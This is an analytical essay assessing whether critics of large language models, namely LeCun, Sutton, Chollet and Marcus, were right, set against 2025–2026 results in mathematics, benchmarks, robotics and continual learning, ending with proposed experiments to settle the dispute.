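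LeCun has made one forecast with a date. AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports that in January 2025 he expected a new kind of architecture within three to five years, so between 2028 and 2030 at the latest. After that, he said, nobody "in their right mind" would use current systems as the central component of an AI system. A month later he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This claim is harder to test because developers have added much more than scale. LeCun does accept that language models are useful, especially for writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

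### Sutton's argument from experience

Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, set out his case against large language models in 2025 in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system with a goal can find out whether an action was right by observing what happens next. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but in Sutton's view that training doesn't define the right thing to say.

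Sutton's other premise is that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning how a particular company works and what its clients like. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so Sutton concludes that it cannot learn on the job and that systems that can will replace it.

Patel objected that developers do give language models goals. They use reinforcement learning to train them on hard mathematics, and one such model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. He made this distinction a year before the mathematical results of 2026, so those results are weak evidence against his view.

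Patel also asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton granted that it could in principle. But he said that whenever researchers had started from human knowledge, they had become attached to it and lost to methods that scaled better. He offered a psychological explanation for this, which he called speculation. His argument is a good reason to fund people who start elsewhere, but it does not show that language models cannot lead to general AI.

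On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. He concedes that a model that gets only a pass or fail at the end of a task learns at most one bit from it, even if the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long. Animals clearly learn much more from a similar stretch of experience.

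Sutton now has a company working on the problem, Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from 2026, they explain why a developer can't simply keep training a released model on each new conversation. Every update changes weights that also store older knowledge, so the model forgets what it knew. They propose two changes:

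- Each weight gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns. Most weights then barely move when a new example arrives.
- The network keeps adding new units with random weights, so that it does not run out of fresh material for new concepts.

Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within "the next couple years". Javed thinks the method could work for the current kind of large model, but only if a developer uses it to train a new one from scratch.

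### Chollet on skill and learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows and how much experience it needs. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training examples, so a high score does not necessarily indicate intelligence. Making a language model larger and training it on more text may therefore increase its skill without making it learn more efficiently.

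Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests and said in advance that rapid improvement on the third version would be real progress. That was more useful than a deadline for language models to fail, which he did not set. The improvement came within six months, which is the clearest case of a sceptic's own test producing evidence against the sceptic's view.

The rest of the argument depends on how one counts experience. GPT-6 Astra was efficient during the games, but it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Transformer makes a similar comparison with driving. Its writer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, while the software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that would take about 6.7 million hours, over 130,000 times as long as the writer's lessons.

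The gap shows how inefficient current learning methods can be, although Waymo's software is not a language model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner driver has spent at least 15 years seeing and moving, with a brain that evolved to do both. Chollet's definition requires allowing for such prior knowledge, but nobody knows how much to allow for a person or for a language model.

### Marcus on symbols

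Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules that apply to every case. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Someone who knows the rule for solving it can handle any number of discs. In 2025, Apple researchers found that language models solved small versions and failed on larger ones. Marcus concluded that, instead of the rule, the models had learned patterns that held near their training examples.

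Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a 2026 Tufts University study that tested robot-control models on the same kind of puzzle. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best model without a planner. The hybrid had not been trained on puzzles with four blocks, but it still succeeded in 78% of those trials, while the models without a planner failed them all.

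The hybrid had an advantage, since a symbolic planner is much better suited to a puzzle with a few exact rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi, than to a task like tidying a bedroom. Defenders of language models can also point out that the shortest solution with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 moves for 15 discs. Most people who know the rule would make a mistake if they had to write them all out. A sensible person would write a short program instead, and a language model with a tool for running code can do the same, although Marcus would call that combination a hybrid.

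Gary Marcus wrote in 2025 that anyone who thought language models were a direct route to a general AI that transforms society for the good was "kidding themselves". He also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI will manage ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them yet.

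### What researchers thought in 2025

Articles about this dispute often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its report. In the report's wording, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half worked in North America.

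Probably not all 475 respondents answered the question behind the 76% figure, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered those on general AI, the figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. Even 150 answers would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a large majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong views on general AI were presumably more likely to answer.

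The wording matters more than either, because someone could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect a language model with one or two new ideas to succeed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". He might well have answered "unlikely" without thinking that language models were a dead end. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was new at the time, among the "current approaches".

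In another part of the survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, so Marcus's view was quite common among these researchers.

AAAI does not seem to have repeated its question. A different 2025 survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked about achievements, including whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with Claude in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. If the chance was the same every year, the higher estimate implied about a 15% chance of success in the first 18 months, and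 the lower one about 3.5%. Both groups expected a longer wait, but the more optimistic group's estimate made such an early proof about four times as likely.

### The forecasts and the results

| Forecast | Made | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: nobody sensible will build AI systems around current models | January 2025 | 2028–2030 | The leading systems are still built around LLMs |
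| Marcus: AI will fall short on the ten tasks in his bet | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | None done by September, according to Marcus |
| Marcus: the gains from scaling are already fading | October 2025 | At once | OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February |
| Sutton: Oak Lab will greatly improve continual learning | 2026 | About 2028 | Not yet due |

Marcus made his remark about fading gains in a lecture described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He was right that scaling laws are observed trends, not laws of nature, but his claim that the trend was ending was badly timed. The other forecasts are still open, and the sceptics mostly avoided making predictions that could fail so soon, so they have lost fewer explicit predictions than the headlines of 2026 might suggest.

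The mathematical results are the most striking evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. On Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of very hard problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI later reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and Epoch AI now considers the tier saturated.

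These results refute the claim that language models can only imitate what people have already written, because nobody had written these proofs. Marcus had called the models "deeply flawed imitators" as recently as October 2025. The results are much less relevant to LeCun's argument, which concerns the physical world. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, since a computer can often check whether an answer or a proof is correct. Marcus suspected that GPT-6 Astra would also do best where results can be verified.

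The Remote Labor Index is a better test of that suspicion. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional did. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026, so the earlier score was not a sign of a permanent barrier.

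The same index also supports the sceptics to some extent. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21%, so the model that had almost completed Tier 4 still fell short on roughly four out of five freelance projects. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had declared that general AI had arrived with this model but, as Expansión notes, gave no definition. Marcus objected that this confused the debate, and the freelance results support him on this point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful earlier in the year, when he told an interviewer that he considered himself "70 to 80%" of the way there and expected the rest within a couple of years. Brockman meant almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, which excludes the physical world that concerns LeCun.

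### Household robots and learning on the job

No robot can yet do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home. In trials in November 2026, language models could not get a humanoid robot to load a washing machine, which fits LeCun's argument well. Some researchers have changed direction for such reasons. The Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models.

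But no rival direction has produced a household robot either, so a funder can learn very little from the failure about which direction to drop. Better control software doubled one model's success with real robotic arms, so part of the difficulty lies outside the language model. LeCun needs a comparison in which a robot with his kind of system succeeds and an equally well-equipped robot with a language model fails.

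Learning on the job is harder to assess, because language models do learn something during a task. In ARC-AGI-3, they worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. Javed answers that information in a model's context changes its state without changing what it has learned. The model loses that knowledge when the context is gone, unless it has saved it in notes.

Developers have begun to update weights after release, but in a limited way. Javed counts two models from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, as examples of continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates a shared model in one batch. Users can't teach their own copy something specific this way.

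An employer would want to know whether good notes are enough for a language model to learn a job. A person with severe memory loss can do a lot with a notebook, but probably could not become an expert that way. A language model already has the expertise and may only need notes on the details of a particular office. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index do not settle this, because each is a separate piece of work. A test would have to last for months and reward an agent for improving at the same job.

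### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. Its approach builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA model compresses its input into a more abstract description that omits details such as the leaves, and predicts only how this description will change. A robot could use these predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one. Transformer reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, allowed a robot to move unfamiliar objects on command.

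LeCun's most substantial research since then is a theorem he proved with David Klindt and Randall Balestriero, described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). They proved that LeJEPA, one version of a JEPA model, can use images alone to recover the quantities that produced them, such as the angles of a robot's joints. It recovers these quantities up to a rotation, which means that a fixed linear formula can convert the model's numbers into the true ones. The proof assumes that the quantities follow a normal distribution and that the training data covers the possible situations evenly.

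The researchers also tried this on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's positions evenly, the model's numbers explained about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, the numbers never explained more than 50%.

That difference complicates LeCun's larger plan. A robot that makes coffee spends most of its time in a few positions near the kitchen counter, so useful work produces the uneven data that the model learns badly from. The robot might have to spend part of its time exploring just to collect more even data. Current world models were brittle in tests reported in a second paper from the same week.

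Klindt and Balestriero work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Brown University, so it is not clear how much of this research belongs to AMI Labs. The company gave no date for its first world model when it announced its funding. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. This is reasonable for a company less than a year old and is hardly evidence against JEPA. But LeCun does not yet have a system that can do something important that language models cannot.

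### Is GPT-6 Astra still a language model?

GPT-6 Astra wrote shorthand rules for itself in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called these rules "extraordinarily" vindicating, but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. A defender of language models could describe the same behaviour as one more thing a large network learned to do with text.

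Marcus holds that reliable planning needs explicit symbols, and the games support this claim. He has also long recommended hybrids, in which engineers combine a neural network with classical symbolic methods. GPT-6 Astra apparently wrote its own symbols, as text, without a planner that engineers had built for it. If so, a language model can acquire the ability Marcus considered missing without such a hybrid. But he is right that OpenAI has revealed too little for outsiders to be sure.

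In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts thousands of problems and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. This is learning from experience in roughly Sutton's sense, although it stops when the model is released. This training produced most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, so Sutton was right that imitation was not enough, but developers added his method to language models instead of replacing them.

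Whether the sceptics were right depends on which of these directions they meant:

| Description of the direction | Does it include GPT-6 Astra? | Is it a dead end? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text and nothing else | No | Probably, but the leading developers have moved on from it |
| A large network that learns to predict text, then gets reinforcement learning and tools | Yes | Disputed |
| Learning from data with large neural networks | Yes, along with JEPA and Oak Lab's designs | Nobody in this dispute thinks so |

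The middle description is the one that matters to a funder because the leading companies are pursuing it. People could still dispute its boundary. Suppose Oak Lab used its own learning rules to train a new model on text, and the model then kept learning from each user for years. It would still begin by predicting text, but Sutton could fairly say that its most important ability came from his idea. Both sides could avoid this dispute by agreeing now that a system whose weights are fixed at release belongs to the present direction, and one that learns continually from its own experience does not.

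### Observations that would count

With that line drawn, most of the dispute becomes testable:

| Question | Would favour the sceptics | Would favour the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world (LeCun) | Robots with JEPA models do housework in unfamiliar homes, while robots with language models and equally good control software cannot | Robots with language models pass the coffee test, or improve steadily with each new model |
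| Learning on the job (Sutton) | Over six months in one job, agents with notes stop improving after a few weeks, while agents that update their weights continue | Agents with notes improve about as fast as human employees |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Scores on a new kind of test stay low until developers train on similar tasks | New models do well on such a test soon after its release, without training for it |
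| Reliable symbols (Marcus) | A model that masters a game fails when the game has twice as many parts | Its success rate hardly changes as the game grows |

The experiment on enlarged games is the cheapest, and a small team could run it in a few weeks. It should let the model run code in one condition but not the other, since Marcus would interpret the two results differently. The six-month comparison costs more, and Sutton's side does not yet have a strong enough agent to enter. Until it does, researchers can measure whether agents with notes stop improving. If they stop early, that would be a serious problem for defenders of language models, even if no rival does better.

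More records in mathematics would now do little to settle the question, because Sutton excluded mathematics in advance and LeCun's argument is about understanding the physical world. More failures by household robots would also do little to settle it while robots built on every approach are failing. LeCun's deadline will be more informative. If the leading systems of 2030 are still built around a language model, his forecast will have been wrong, though he could still be right that such systems will never understand the physical world as well as people do.
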